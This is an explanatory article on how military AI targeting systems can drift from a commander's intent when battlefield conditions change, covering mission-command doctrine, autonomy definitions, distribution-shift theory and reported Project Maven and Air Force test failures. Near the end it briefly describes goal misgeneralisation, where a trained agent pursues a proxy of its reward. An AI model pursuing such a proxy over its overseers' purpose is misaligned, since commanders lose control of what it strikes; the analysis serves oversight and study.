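# Keeping military AI within the commander's intent when battlefield conditions change

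## What has to be controlled, and what commander's intent is

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for targets, to rank them and, in some weapons, to finish an attack after a person has launched it. Engineers train and test these systems on particular terrain, weather, vehicles and enemy habits. Soldiers then use them where some of these conditions differ, and the situation may change again after launch, when often nobody can check each strike. Keeping military AI within the commander's intent means making sure it still serves the commander's purpose when conditions change in these ways. Computer science, psychology and law are all relevant, but the standard of success comes from military doctrine. Officers have worked for a century and a half on how to instruct subordinates they cannot reach when the plan fails.

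### Commander's intent and mission command

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state, which subordinates use as a guide when the plan no longer fits. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes this three-part form from Australian doctrine. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, a U.S. Army commander instead writes an expanded purpose, a list of key tasks and an end state, and the purpose has to cover what the larger force is trying to do as well as the unit's own mission. Some Marines would leave method out. The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* argues that intent should state what the commander means to do to the enemy and should not suggest how. This difference matters when a machine receives the order, because software settings can express method (where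 to search, for how long, for what) fairly easily but can hardly express purpose at all.

In mission command, the commander sets intent and limits, and subordinates choose how to act. The Prussian army developed this approach about 150 years ago under the name *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. NATO has since adopted it for the whole alliance, although Hepworth and colleagues note that Western armies differ a good deal in how they practise it. According to a maxim reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, the higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general the order, with the next level down adding whatever precision seems necessary. Subordinates' freedom is still limited, and an earlier edition of U.S. Army doctrine describes it as "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent".

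A subordinate can depart from the letter of an order because each task in it rests on the commander's guess, made during planning, about what action will achieve the purpose. If the situation changes, that guess may be wrong even though the purpose still holds. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* treats the purpose, the "why", as the enduring part of a mission and the tasks as the part that may change. A subordinate who knows only the task can carry on or stop and ask, but one who also knows the purpose can recognise when the task no longer serves it and do something that isn't in the order but that the commander would have wanted. Knowing the purpose lets the subordinate change the method, but the commander's limits, the rules of engagement and the law of war still apply.

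### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a commander has to get a column across a river. Enemy self-propelled guns (artillery mounted on its own vehicle) are hiding in nearby farmland, within range of the crossing. The commander sends loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. They are set to destroy self-propelled guns inside a 10 km by 10 km box for two hours. The purpose is a safe crossing. After forty minutes, with eighty minutes of the search left, the guns drive out of the box, and farm and rescue vehicles drive in.

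A lieutenant given the same order and intent would stop hunting in the farmland. He would also ask where the guns went, since many self-propelled guns can fire 20 km or more and could still shell the crossing from outside the box. He might report the move, ask permission to follow the guns, or urge a delay. The munitions' software specifies a box, a time limit and a class of target, but nothing in it refers to the river.

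Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bunker, consider whether a machine can meet each principle that mission command requires of a subordinate. They rule out mutual trust, because a machine cannot return the confidence a commander may gain in it. For shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative they answer "yes and no", depending on context, and they note that a machine is more likely to misinterpret its orders in harder settings. For risk acceptance they answer yes, because a machine can quantify risk and choose accordingly. That answer seems generous, because the machine's estimates depend on the conditions its designers foresaw. In the example, the risk that matters involves a rescue crew that nobody foresaw.

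### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Commander's intent enters the targeting process at the start. The Joint Chiefs of Staff teach a joint targeting cycle that begins with the end state and the commander's objectives, and the U.S. Marine Corps uses the word "intent" in the title of its first phase. Staffs then develop and prioritise targets, match capabilities to them, bring the choice to the commander, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the result. This cycle suits targets that staffs know about in advance. The Department of Defense's joint targeting manual separates these planned targets from targets of opportunity, which are unplanned or unanticipated, and includes a faster procedure called dynamic targeting.

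Soldiers usually list the steps of dynamic targeting as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the example, a surveillance drone detects engine heat under trees (find). Analysts locate the source and identify it as a self-propelled gun (fix), and sensors follow it as it moves (track). The target step is the decision about whether a strike on the gun serves the commander's objectives, whether it is lawful, which weapon to use, and who approves it. The strike comes next (engage), followed by an assessment of what the weapon hit and whether the crossing needs another strike (assess).

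A decision support system is software that fuses data and proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve. It is used in the steps before engagement and sometimes in the assessment. Ukraine's Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, now combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. The American counterpart for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College Press, cites a finding that with AI, the fire support element of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. Pfaff's explanation is that machines sort and correlate data and suggest what it might mean, so people who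 used to assemble the picture now judge it.

Most writers on weapons cite the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon may track the selected target, time the shot and home in. Some "fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous although they lock on after launch. Their crews follow procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field when it switches on. This safeguard depends on the scene staying much the same between selection and switch-on, so a change of conditions can defeat a semi-autonomous weapon too.

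An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". All the steps from find to engage can therefore take place after the last human decision, which sets a kind of target, a place and a time. The directive distinguishes these weapons from semi-autonomous ones through its definition of a specific target group, which includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. If the commander's operator had marked one battery of guns on a screen and sent the munitions against it, they would have been semi-autonomous. They are autonomous when the order is to destroy any self-propelled gun in the box.

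The line is less clear for software. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue in its *Defining Autonomy* that the lethal decision is moving into the program that assigns drones to targets, while people still look for autonomy in the drone. They would count any agent, including a program, as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without a human. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the question some urgency by ordering the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, asks for the existing terms to be updated, not replaced. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

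### The loop and the people around it

Much of the public debate uses different terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, and notes that the categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. A sophisticated weapon can therefore be less autonomous than a crude one.

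The phrases are less official than they sound. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revised directive does not use it either. The phrases also describe a situation more than a machine. An operator watching the munitions over the farmland is on the loop while the radio link works and out of the loop when the enemy jams the link, even though the weapon has not changed.

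A typical drone strike in Ukraine, in which a single small drone hits a target, involves three to six people, according to CSIS. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision. A larger headquarters has a targeting team with members from the fire support, intelligence, operations and plans cells, according to an older Army manual, *FM 6-20-10*.

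Five roles matter most for control. The commander sets the intent and the limits, authorises the use of force and answers for it. The operator launches the weapon, watches it if possible, and can abort. The analyst decides what the sensor data show or, increasingly, whether to believe the software's interpretation of them. The legal adviser tells the commander whether the weapon and the planned attack are lawful. The tester, who has usually finished work long before the battle, establishes the operating envelope, which is the stated range of place, time, weather, target type and enemy measures within which the system has been shown to work. The tester may be the only person who knows that nobody tried the munitions against farm machinery, and the commander can't take this into account unless someone passes it on.

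### Three gaps

Control can fail when the commander's intent is turned into instructions for a machine. The commander wants a safe crossing, but the munitions accept only coordinates, a duration and a target class. These instructions serve the commander's purpose as long as the guns are in the box and little else there looks like a gun. Human subordinates use training and common sense to fill in what their orders leave out. Hepworth and colleagues mention attempts to write more of this down for machines, such as JSwarm, a command language for robot swarms that its designers modelled on the Australian Aboriginal language Jingulu. Hepworth and colleagues call JSwarm an initial bridge between the phrasing of doctrine and what a computer can represent. They also observe that simple tasks translate well, while broad missions have implied actions and dependencies that require wider context. Better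 target recognition does not solve this problem. Even a recogniser that never made a mistake would send a munition into an abandoned gun with rescuers working beside it, because the gun would still be in the target class, inside the box and within the two hours.

Control can also fail when conditions change and the software's behaviour no longer matches its instructions. A person can read "self-propelled gun" as an instruction, but the software applies a score that training has attached to certain shapes, heat patterns and movements. Tests show how the software scores the vehicles and backgrounds in the test set. A tracked rescue vehicle with a raised crane may lie outside that set, and it may score high for no reason that a gunner would recognise. The next section explains mathematically why accuracy can collapse in this way.

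If a munition then dives on the rescue vehicle at minute seventy, it is still within its area and time limits. The Department of Defense requires such limits, but they would not prevent this error. The department calls the result an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Its definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" alongside jamming, decoys and software errors, so a weapon can fail by that definition even when every component works.

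The remaining gap is between what the machine does and a human's chance to notice and correct it. The directive describes a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. To do that, they need a working link, an image clear enough to tell a gun from a crane, authority to abort, and enough time. Suppose the munition takes twelve seconds from recognition to impact and the video arrives three seconds late. The operator then has nine seconds to see the vehicle, doubt the software's label and send the abort signal, and may have to watch other munitions at the same time.

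An enemy can jam the link itself. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that forces should delegate more authority to the machine, within the commander's intent, so that a mission can survive jamming. That is a reasonable response to losing the radio signal, but it helps the rescue crew only if the instructions already include the purpose and the recogniser still works in the changed scene. Once the link is lost, there is no way left to correct a mistake in either.

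Decision support software has the same gaps, even though a person approves every strike. The staff turns the commander's priorities into ranking rules. The rankings may go wrong when traffic or enemy habits change, and an analyst working down a long list has to notice. How much the analyst can notice depends on the kind of output. In Pfaff's example, a program labels an object a tank, and an operator can check the label against the sensor data. An operator can't check a forecast of enemy intentions or a recommended plan this way before the decision is due. Even afterwards, the outcome may not show whether the forecast or plan was good, since a sound plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck.

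## Why a system that passed its tests can fail in new conditions

The software that classifies a warm shape under trees as a self-propelled gun or another vehicle is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers give it images labelled with the right answer ("gun" or "other vehicle") and adjust the parameters until the average error on those examples is as low as they can make it. They then measure the error on a test set, usually a part of the same collection that they held back from training. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, point out that no theory tells a developer in advance how well a model will do. The developer measures the test error and assumes that later inputs will resemble the test set.

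Let P be the probability distribution behind the training and test examples, meaning how often each kind of image occurs together with each answer, and let Q be the distribution that the system meets in use. The engineers have estimated the model's error on P, but the commander needs to know its error on Q. If P and Q are the same, a large test set gives a fairly good estimate of both. If they differ, which is called distribution shift, a score of 97% that is correct for P may be badly wrong for Q.

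Engineers call a system brittle when its performance drops sharply in new conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that the change causing the drop may be one a human would expect to be irrelevant. It describes a hypothetical case in which engineers train a weapon on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the weapon more closely to Europe, and it eventually performs badly in the tropics even though its training data included tropical images.

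Staying inside the operating envelope also does not guarantee that the model has learned the conditions it will meet there. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the conditions that engineers have specified from the subset that the model has learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the specification, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training pictures for the model to learn it. Such gaps arise partly because some data are too expensive or dangerous to collect, which must be true of close-up images of enemy artillery in action.

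### Four ways for conditions to change

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) clarified inconsistent terminology by sorting types of shift by which part of the data distribution changes and which part stays the same.

The inputs may change, for example when snow or smoke covers the farmland, or when the drone looks down at a steeper angle than in the training images. The right answer for a given image stays the same, but the system sees different images. Researchers call this covariate shift. P(x), the probability of each image, changes, while P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the image, does not. Hodge and colleagues add causes inside the machine, such as a blurred camera, a worn sensor mounting that vibrates, or a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit.

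In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the share of each class of object, P(y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. This can happen when guns leave an area and farm traffic arrives.

The meaning of a cue can also change. Suppose a green six-wheeled truck on a certain road is carrying shells in the first week of a war. A month later, the army has lent its trucks to an aid agency, and the same truck is carrying flour. The right answer for an identical image is now different, so P(y|x) itself has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift and rate it the hardest kind of shift that researchers had tackled.

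The enemy also changes conditions on purpose. Camouflage changes the inputs, a plywood gun changes what a gun-shaped outline means, and hiding a few real guns in heavy civilian traffic changes the mix of military and civilian objects. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, with spam filters and network intrusion in mind, observe that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift. An adversary is also worse than bad weather in one respect, because it looks for the software's weak points.

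Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which two parts of the distribution change together, because they considered them rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Such cases are probably not so rare in war, where a winter offensive can change the ground, the traffic and the enemy's habits in the same week. Theorists have since made some progress. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), the most popular assumptions are still that the inputs change or that the mix changes, partly because these keep the computation manageable. Critics have found that neither assumption is sufficient by itself for common tasks, and the paper develops a model that allows both changes at once in a restricted form.

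### The same detector with fewer guns to find

A change in the mix of vehicles is easy to underrate because it can make a detector's flags less reliable even when the detector performs as well as before. Suppose a detector finds 90% of guns and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. If 20% of 10,000 vehicles are guns, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 guns and 160 of the 8,000 other vehicles, so about 92% of its 1,960 flags are right. If only 1% are guns, it flags 90 of the 100 guns and 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles, so about 31% of its 288 flags are right. An operator who learned to trust the detector when guns were common will be wrong about most of its flags when guns are rare.

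Meanwhile, the detector's overall accuracy has risen from 96.4% in the old vehicle mix to 97.9% in the new one, because most vehicles are now easy negatives. A staff that tracked only overall accuracy would report an improvement.

If somebody knows the new mix of vehicles, the correction is simple. A flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a gun by 45 (90% divided by 2%), so odds of 1 to 4 become about 11 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become slightly less than 1 to 2. But this calculation assumes that the 2% false-flag rate still holds, and that rate is an average over different types of vehicle. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary vehicles and 30% of tracked recovery cranes. The average is 2% if cranes make up about 3% of the non-guns. If rescue work raises their share to a quarter, the average passes 8%. At starting odds of 1 to 99, only about one flag in ten is then a gun,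 even though the detector's error rate for each type of vehicle is the same as in the tests.

### What the error bound promises

The best-known general result on shift comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h chosen from some family of classifiers, and leaving out a term for finite samples that shrinks as the samples grow, it reads:

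ε(Q) ≤ ε(P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here ε(P) and ε(Q) are h's error rates in the old and new conditions, and d(P, Q) measures the distance between the two conditions. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any single classifier in the family achieves.

Half of the distance d is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often a pair disagrees on images from P and how often it disagrees on images from Q. The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On Q, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is also wrong. The two disagree on Q at a rate at most ½ d higher than on P, and on P they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Together, these limits show that the error rate of h on Q is at most the sum of the three terms on the right.

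In a hypothetical case, a detector has a 3% error rate on summer images. The pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate changes most between seasons disagrees on 4% of summer images and 24% of winter ones, so ½ d is 20%. If λ is 2%, the winter error is at most 3% + 20% + 2% = 25%. Engineers can estimate the distance d without knowing which vehicles the images show. They mix images from both conditions and train a classifier to tell which condition each came from. The more easily the classifier can tell them apart, the greater the distance. Finding the best such classifier usually takes too much computation, so in practice engineers approximate it.

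The bound limits how large the winter error can be but doesn't predict it. If a family of classifiers is flexible enough to contain two that agree on every summer image and disagree on every snowy one, ½ d reaches 100% and the bound on the winter error is above 100%, which rules nothing out. The detector might still work well in snow. A bound this loose is not unusual, because large neural networks are flexible and snow is easy to tell from grass.

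A more serious limitation is that λ depends on the right answers in the new conditions, which nobody has at the start. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expect labelling rules to differ little in practice. That is reasonable for their example of a spam filter moved from one user to another, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but much less reasonable when an enemy is building decoys. The bound also concerns average error over all vehicles, which, as the base-rate example showed, can fall while the flags become less trustworthy.

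Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that no method with labels only from the old conditions can do without λ in general. One of their constructions uses points on a line. Every training point sits at an odd-numbered mark and has the label 0. Every point in the new conditions sits at an even-numbered mark and has the label 1. Each classifier available to the learner cuts the line in two. No mark ever changes its label, and if the marks are close together, any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of old points as of new ones, so the measured distance is tiny. Yet the classifier that was perfect in training labels every point 0 and is wrong about almost every point in the new conditions. The case is artificial, but it shows that a small distance and an unchanged labelling rule are not enough to ensure that a classifier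 will work in new conditions.

A popular engineering remedy, training a network to learn internal features that look alike in both conditions, can also fail. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample in which the features match and the training error is small, but the classifier still fails. The theory is also simplified in that it mostly compares one fixed P with one fixed Q. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) attempts to address deployments whose conditions keep switching, which is closer to a battle.

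### What footage cannot show without labels

Engineers can use fresh drone footage to estimate how well a detector is now doing if they know what kind of shift has occurred. Suppose fog appears in 5% of the test images and in half of today's. An engineer can count each foggy test image ten times as heavily and each clear one about half as heavily. If the detector errs on 2% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, the estimated error rises from about 3% to 11%. This technique, called importance weighting, works only if the test set includes some foggy images. It also assumes that the right answer for a given image has not changed, an assumption common to methods of this type, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). That paper addresses cases where the population changes and the data deteriorate together, as when smoke rises while the traffic is changing.

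If only the mix of vehicles has changed, the new mix can be estimated from the share of vehicles the detector flags. Suppose the detector still finds 90% of guns and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. If it flags 2.88% of a large number of vehicles, guns must make up 1% of the traffic. But it would also flag 2.88% if there were no guns and the false-flag rate had risen from 2% to 2.88%, so the count alone can't show which change occurred. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) states that adapting a classifier to new data is infeasible without specific assumptions about how the data has shifted. A munition that scans only a dozen vehicles before it dives also has far too few to estimate the mix.

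Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, show that this problem extends beyond the example. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels ("gun or crane"), which must contain the true label at least, say, 90% of the time for each class. Their proof compares two scenarios with identical training data and identical new footage, which differ only in the true labels of some of the images. A rule that never sees new labels must behave the same way in both scenarios, so to meet the requirement in both, it must return needlessly large sets in one of them. More unlabelled footage does not help. In their experiments on action recognition and shifted images, the sets sometimes contained the true label often enough on average but failed severely for particular classes.

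The proposed remedy is an audit with labels from the new conditions. With five classes of vehicle, 90% coverage for each and 95% confidence in the whole result, the procedure needs at least 51 confirmed examples of every class to give a useful result for that class. Halving the tolerance on the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. In peacetime, a soldier can walk over and look at the vehicle, but during an attack somebody has to confirm what each vehicle was from a second sensor or from the wreckage, which comes too late to inform the strike that produced it.

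Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found a related flaw in the older bounds, some of which include a term for how far the old labelling rule differs from the new one. If the new images lie entirely outside the range of the old ones, the old data don't determine how the old rule would label them, so the term can take any value and can't be estimated. Chen and Xia instead pair each new input mainly with nearby old ones and compare the labels within the pairs. The result has a definite value even when the ranges don't overlap, and they prove that it can be estimated from samples. This is a real advance in measuring shift, but it again requires labels for both the old and new data.

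### Shortcuts and misplaced confidence

Training to minimise average error favours any cue that predicts the label, even if the link is a coincidence. Suppose photographers took 95% of the gun pictures on churned-up ground and 95% of the pictures of other vehicles on roads or grass. Software that looked only at the ground would be right 95% of the time, both on the training pictures and on a test set from the same collection. When ploughing began, it would mistake tractors on the churned-up soil for guns. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A held-back test set is a poor defence against it because the test set contains the same coincidence.

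Stadelmann and colleagues give an example in which a language model was asked how a surgeon was related to a boy. The question said that the surgeon was the boy's father and had refused to operate on his son, but the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. The question closely resembled an old riddle about gender assumptions, which circulates online in many versions and has "mother" as its right answer. Software that summarises field reports for an analyst could make the same kind of mistake if a report nearly matches a familiar pattern but differs in the one detail that counts.

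Software often reports high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, partly because of how it calculates the displayed percentage. A typical classifier gives each class a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98% and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. The gap reflects how far the input lies to one side of the boundary that training drew between the classes, not how close it is to any training example. A burning barn resembles nothing in the training data, but its heat may place it far on the gun side of the boundary. Stadelmann and colleagues make the same point with a curve fitted through scattered points. Where there are no points, the curve may be far off, but it still gives a value, and that value doesn't show that data were missing.

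Software's confidence is calibrated when, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Engineers can check this, but they do so on P. In the base-rate example, a display of "92% gun" beside every flag was accurate in the old mix, but in the new mix only 31% of those flags are right. Stadelmann and colleagues list several ways to improve estimates of uncertainty, such as comparing the outputs of an ensemble of models. These methods take extra computation and expertise, commercial systems often lack them, and none of them rules out confident errors.

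### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A separate check could test whether an image resembles the training data and block classification if it doesn't. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection, and some safety monitors rely on it. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), most theoretical results on it are highly pessimistic. Perfect detection is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, because the same image could come from either source. The paper obtains positive results under stricter conditions, such as when the familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes and the unfamiliar ones lie outside it.

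Those conditions fit some military cases better than others. Heavy snow or a failed sensor may well produce images unlike anything in training, and a check for unfamiliar images has a fair chance of catching them. The image of the aid truck, however, is entirely familiar, and only its meaning has changed. When the mix of vehicles changes, each vehicle may look ordinary, and any warning sign is in the proportions. A good decoy is a harmless object designed to fall within the range of images the software classifies as familiar. The check is therefore least useful when the enemy is clever or when civilians are in military-looking vehicles.

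### Why identical copies fail together

A force usually fields hundreds of munitions with the same software, and the usual expectation of safety in numbers assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose twenty munitions each have a 2% chance of mistaking a certain rescue vehicle for a gun. If the errors were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistake and practically no chance that all twenty munitions made it. If all twenty run the same model and see nearly the same image, there is a 98% chance that none makes the mistake and a 2% chance that all of them do. The average number of errors is 0.4 in both cases.

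Shared errors also make voting less effective. Requiring two of three independent detectors to agree would cut a 2% error rate to about 0.12%, but three identical detectors looking at the same image would leave it at 2%. Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because munitions approach from different angles. Assuming independence can also overstate the risk of error. Stadelmann and colleagues calculate that a system with 95% accuracy on each image will make at least one mistake in 78.5% of items that require 30 images. That figure assumes the mistakes are independent, and it would be 5% if they always occurred together.

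Correlated errors are harder for a commander to manage, because a long run of good results is weak evidence of how the fleet will perform when conditions change for all of it at once. They also help the enemy, since a decoy that fools one munition is likely to fool the rest. A pilot who mistakes a crane for a gun can warn the squadron by radio. But Stadelmann and colleagues note that the vast majority of deployed models do not keep learning, so the munitions will repeat the error until engineers retrain the software and somebody installs the new version.

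### When the instruction parts from the purpose

In the river example, the commander wanted a safe crossing, and the label "gun" only stood in for that goal. The discussion so far has treated the label as the goal itself, but the instruction can also be affected by a shift, with P as the situation during planning and Q as the situation at minute forty.

Suppose that 95% of the guns in the box could threaten the crossing at launch. By minute forty the working battery has left, most of the remaining guns are wrecks, and only 20% could still fire on the column. If the system recognized guns perfectly, the share of its strikes that serve the purpose would fall from 95% to 20%. The detector from the base-rate example also flags things that aren't guns. Assuming it flags working guns and wrecks equally often, the share of its strikes that serve the purpose is the share of flags that are guns multiplied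 by the share of guns that are a threat. That is about 87% at launch (92% × 95%) and about 6% by minute forty (31% × 20%).

The best joint error also has a counterpart here, which is whether any single instruction would have worked in both situations. "Destroy guns that can fire on the crossing" would have, and it would also have covered the guns that drove out of the box. But to follow it, a munition would have to judge whether a gun was in range and in working order, and its camera may show neither. Researchers who train agents by reward have found a learned version of this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues something that merely accompanied the reward during training.

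Tests of a recogniser do not reveal this kind of failure because their labels record what each vehicle is, but not whether destroying it would help the column cross. In the example, retraining on images from the new conditions could raise the 31% but would not change the 20%.

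## Tests of military AI outside its training conditions

Measuring how far a particular system's accuracy falls in new conditions requires running it in those conditions and counting its mistakes. Armed forces have published few such counts, and with little detail. University and defence laboratories describe their tests much more fully but mostly use public images.

### The Air Force's missile detector

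In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first performed well at finding one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. When it then received data from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives the fullest account of the test.

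The 90% in the headline refers to the program's confidence in its own answers, as Simpson described it, not its earlier accuracy. The article gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the size of the fall is unclear. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change lowered the accuracy.

The gap between the system's 90% confidence and its 25% accuracy is more informative, because an analyst who used the confidence score to choose which detections to check would have checked few of them, although about three in four were wrong. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the result was a reason for the Air Force to give up on automatic recognition.

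### Project Maven and the human analysts

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to run image recognition on drone video, and the Maven Smart System later grew out of it. The first trial took place in the Middle East in December 2017. After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time, according to a Defense One report that Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reprinted. Engineers updated the software several times during the trial, and Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy after a week.

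Special operators in Somalia had a worse experience and disconnected an early version of Maven. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) says that more than half of the software's detections were wrong even after it had begun to help the operators. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because false detections can outnumber correct ones when real objects are rare, as in the earlier base-rate example.

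The most widely quoted figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in early 2024 (extract in OODA Loop, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, 2024). Air Force Times reports that Project Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg article, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

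These tests are more than two and a half years old, but Air Force Times reported the results in the present tense in March 2026, during the Iran war. Neither account gives the analysts' own score in bad weather, which a commander would need. If the analysts also fell to about 30%, handing the work back to them would not help, but if they stayed near 84%, bad weather would be a good reason to stop relying on the software.

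Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline. The team also argued that comparing the software with people was unfair, because software can search far more ground and then have a person verify what it finds. That is a reasonable defence of a search tool, but the person can verify only what the software flags, so an analyst would never see a tank that it missed in the snow.

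Manson also reports that algorithms performed worse in new regions. Those that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they couldn't be used to assess whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

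The Americans then redirected satellites, collected images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the algorithms' suppliers retrain them. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes calls to Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms overnight. The scores began to rise. Kraus reports that by May 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, sometimes 70 in a day and once 267. Those numbers show that the staff found the system useful, but they don't measure how many of the suggestions were right.

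Retraining worked in Ukraine, but it took time, and the first days of a war may matter most. The Americans also had satellites, software companies on call and a long column of tanks to photograph. A force that has lost its satellites, or whose enemy hides, may not be able to collect the images it needs to retrain its models.

Some later results are more mixed. Manson says that after an effort to collect images of Chinese ships began in 2023, an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Accuracy at sea was still lower than anyone wanted, and on a boat with a single camera, a little spray could interrupt tracking. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has since set formal evaluation criteria and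 accredited two models, one of them in Maven. Accreditation is progress, but outsiders can't use it to work out a model's error rate in snow or jungle.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, is more optimistic. Its report *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) calls computer vision for imagery mature and identifies slow adoption by institutions as the problem. The report emphasises detecting changes from a known baseline and following objects over time. Maven's record does not refute SCSP, because software could be mature enough for both uses and still fail to identify a vehicle in a region new to it. The record does suggest that claims of maturity should specify the conditions under which they hold.

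### Radar images with the vehicle removed

Controlled experiments can separate changes that occur together in the field. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) studies synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. Its main data set is *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

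Shaya trained a neural network to identify vehicles in images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It identified the vehicle correctly in 96.8% of other images from those scenes, but in 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

Shaya tested how much the network depended on the surroundings by training one version on images with the vehicle blanked out and another on images with everything else blanked out. The version without vehicles still identified the correct vehicle 75.6% of the time in the training scenes, because particular patches of ground went with particular vehicles. In new scenes, its accuracy fell to 6.9%. The version that saw only the vehicle reached 30.8% in new scenes, eight percentage points higher than the network that saw the whole image. Relying on the background therefore reduced accuracy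 in new scenes, but most of the loss remained even without it, so the vehicles themselves must also have looked different there.

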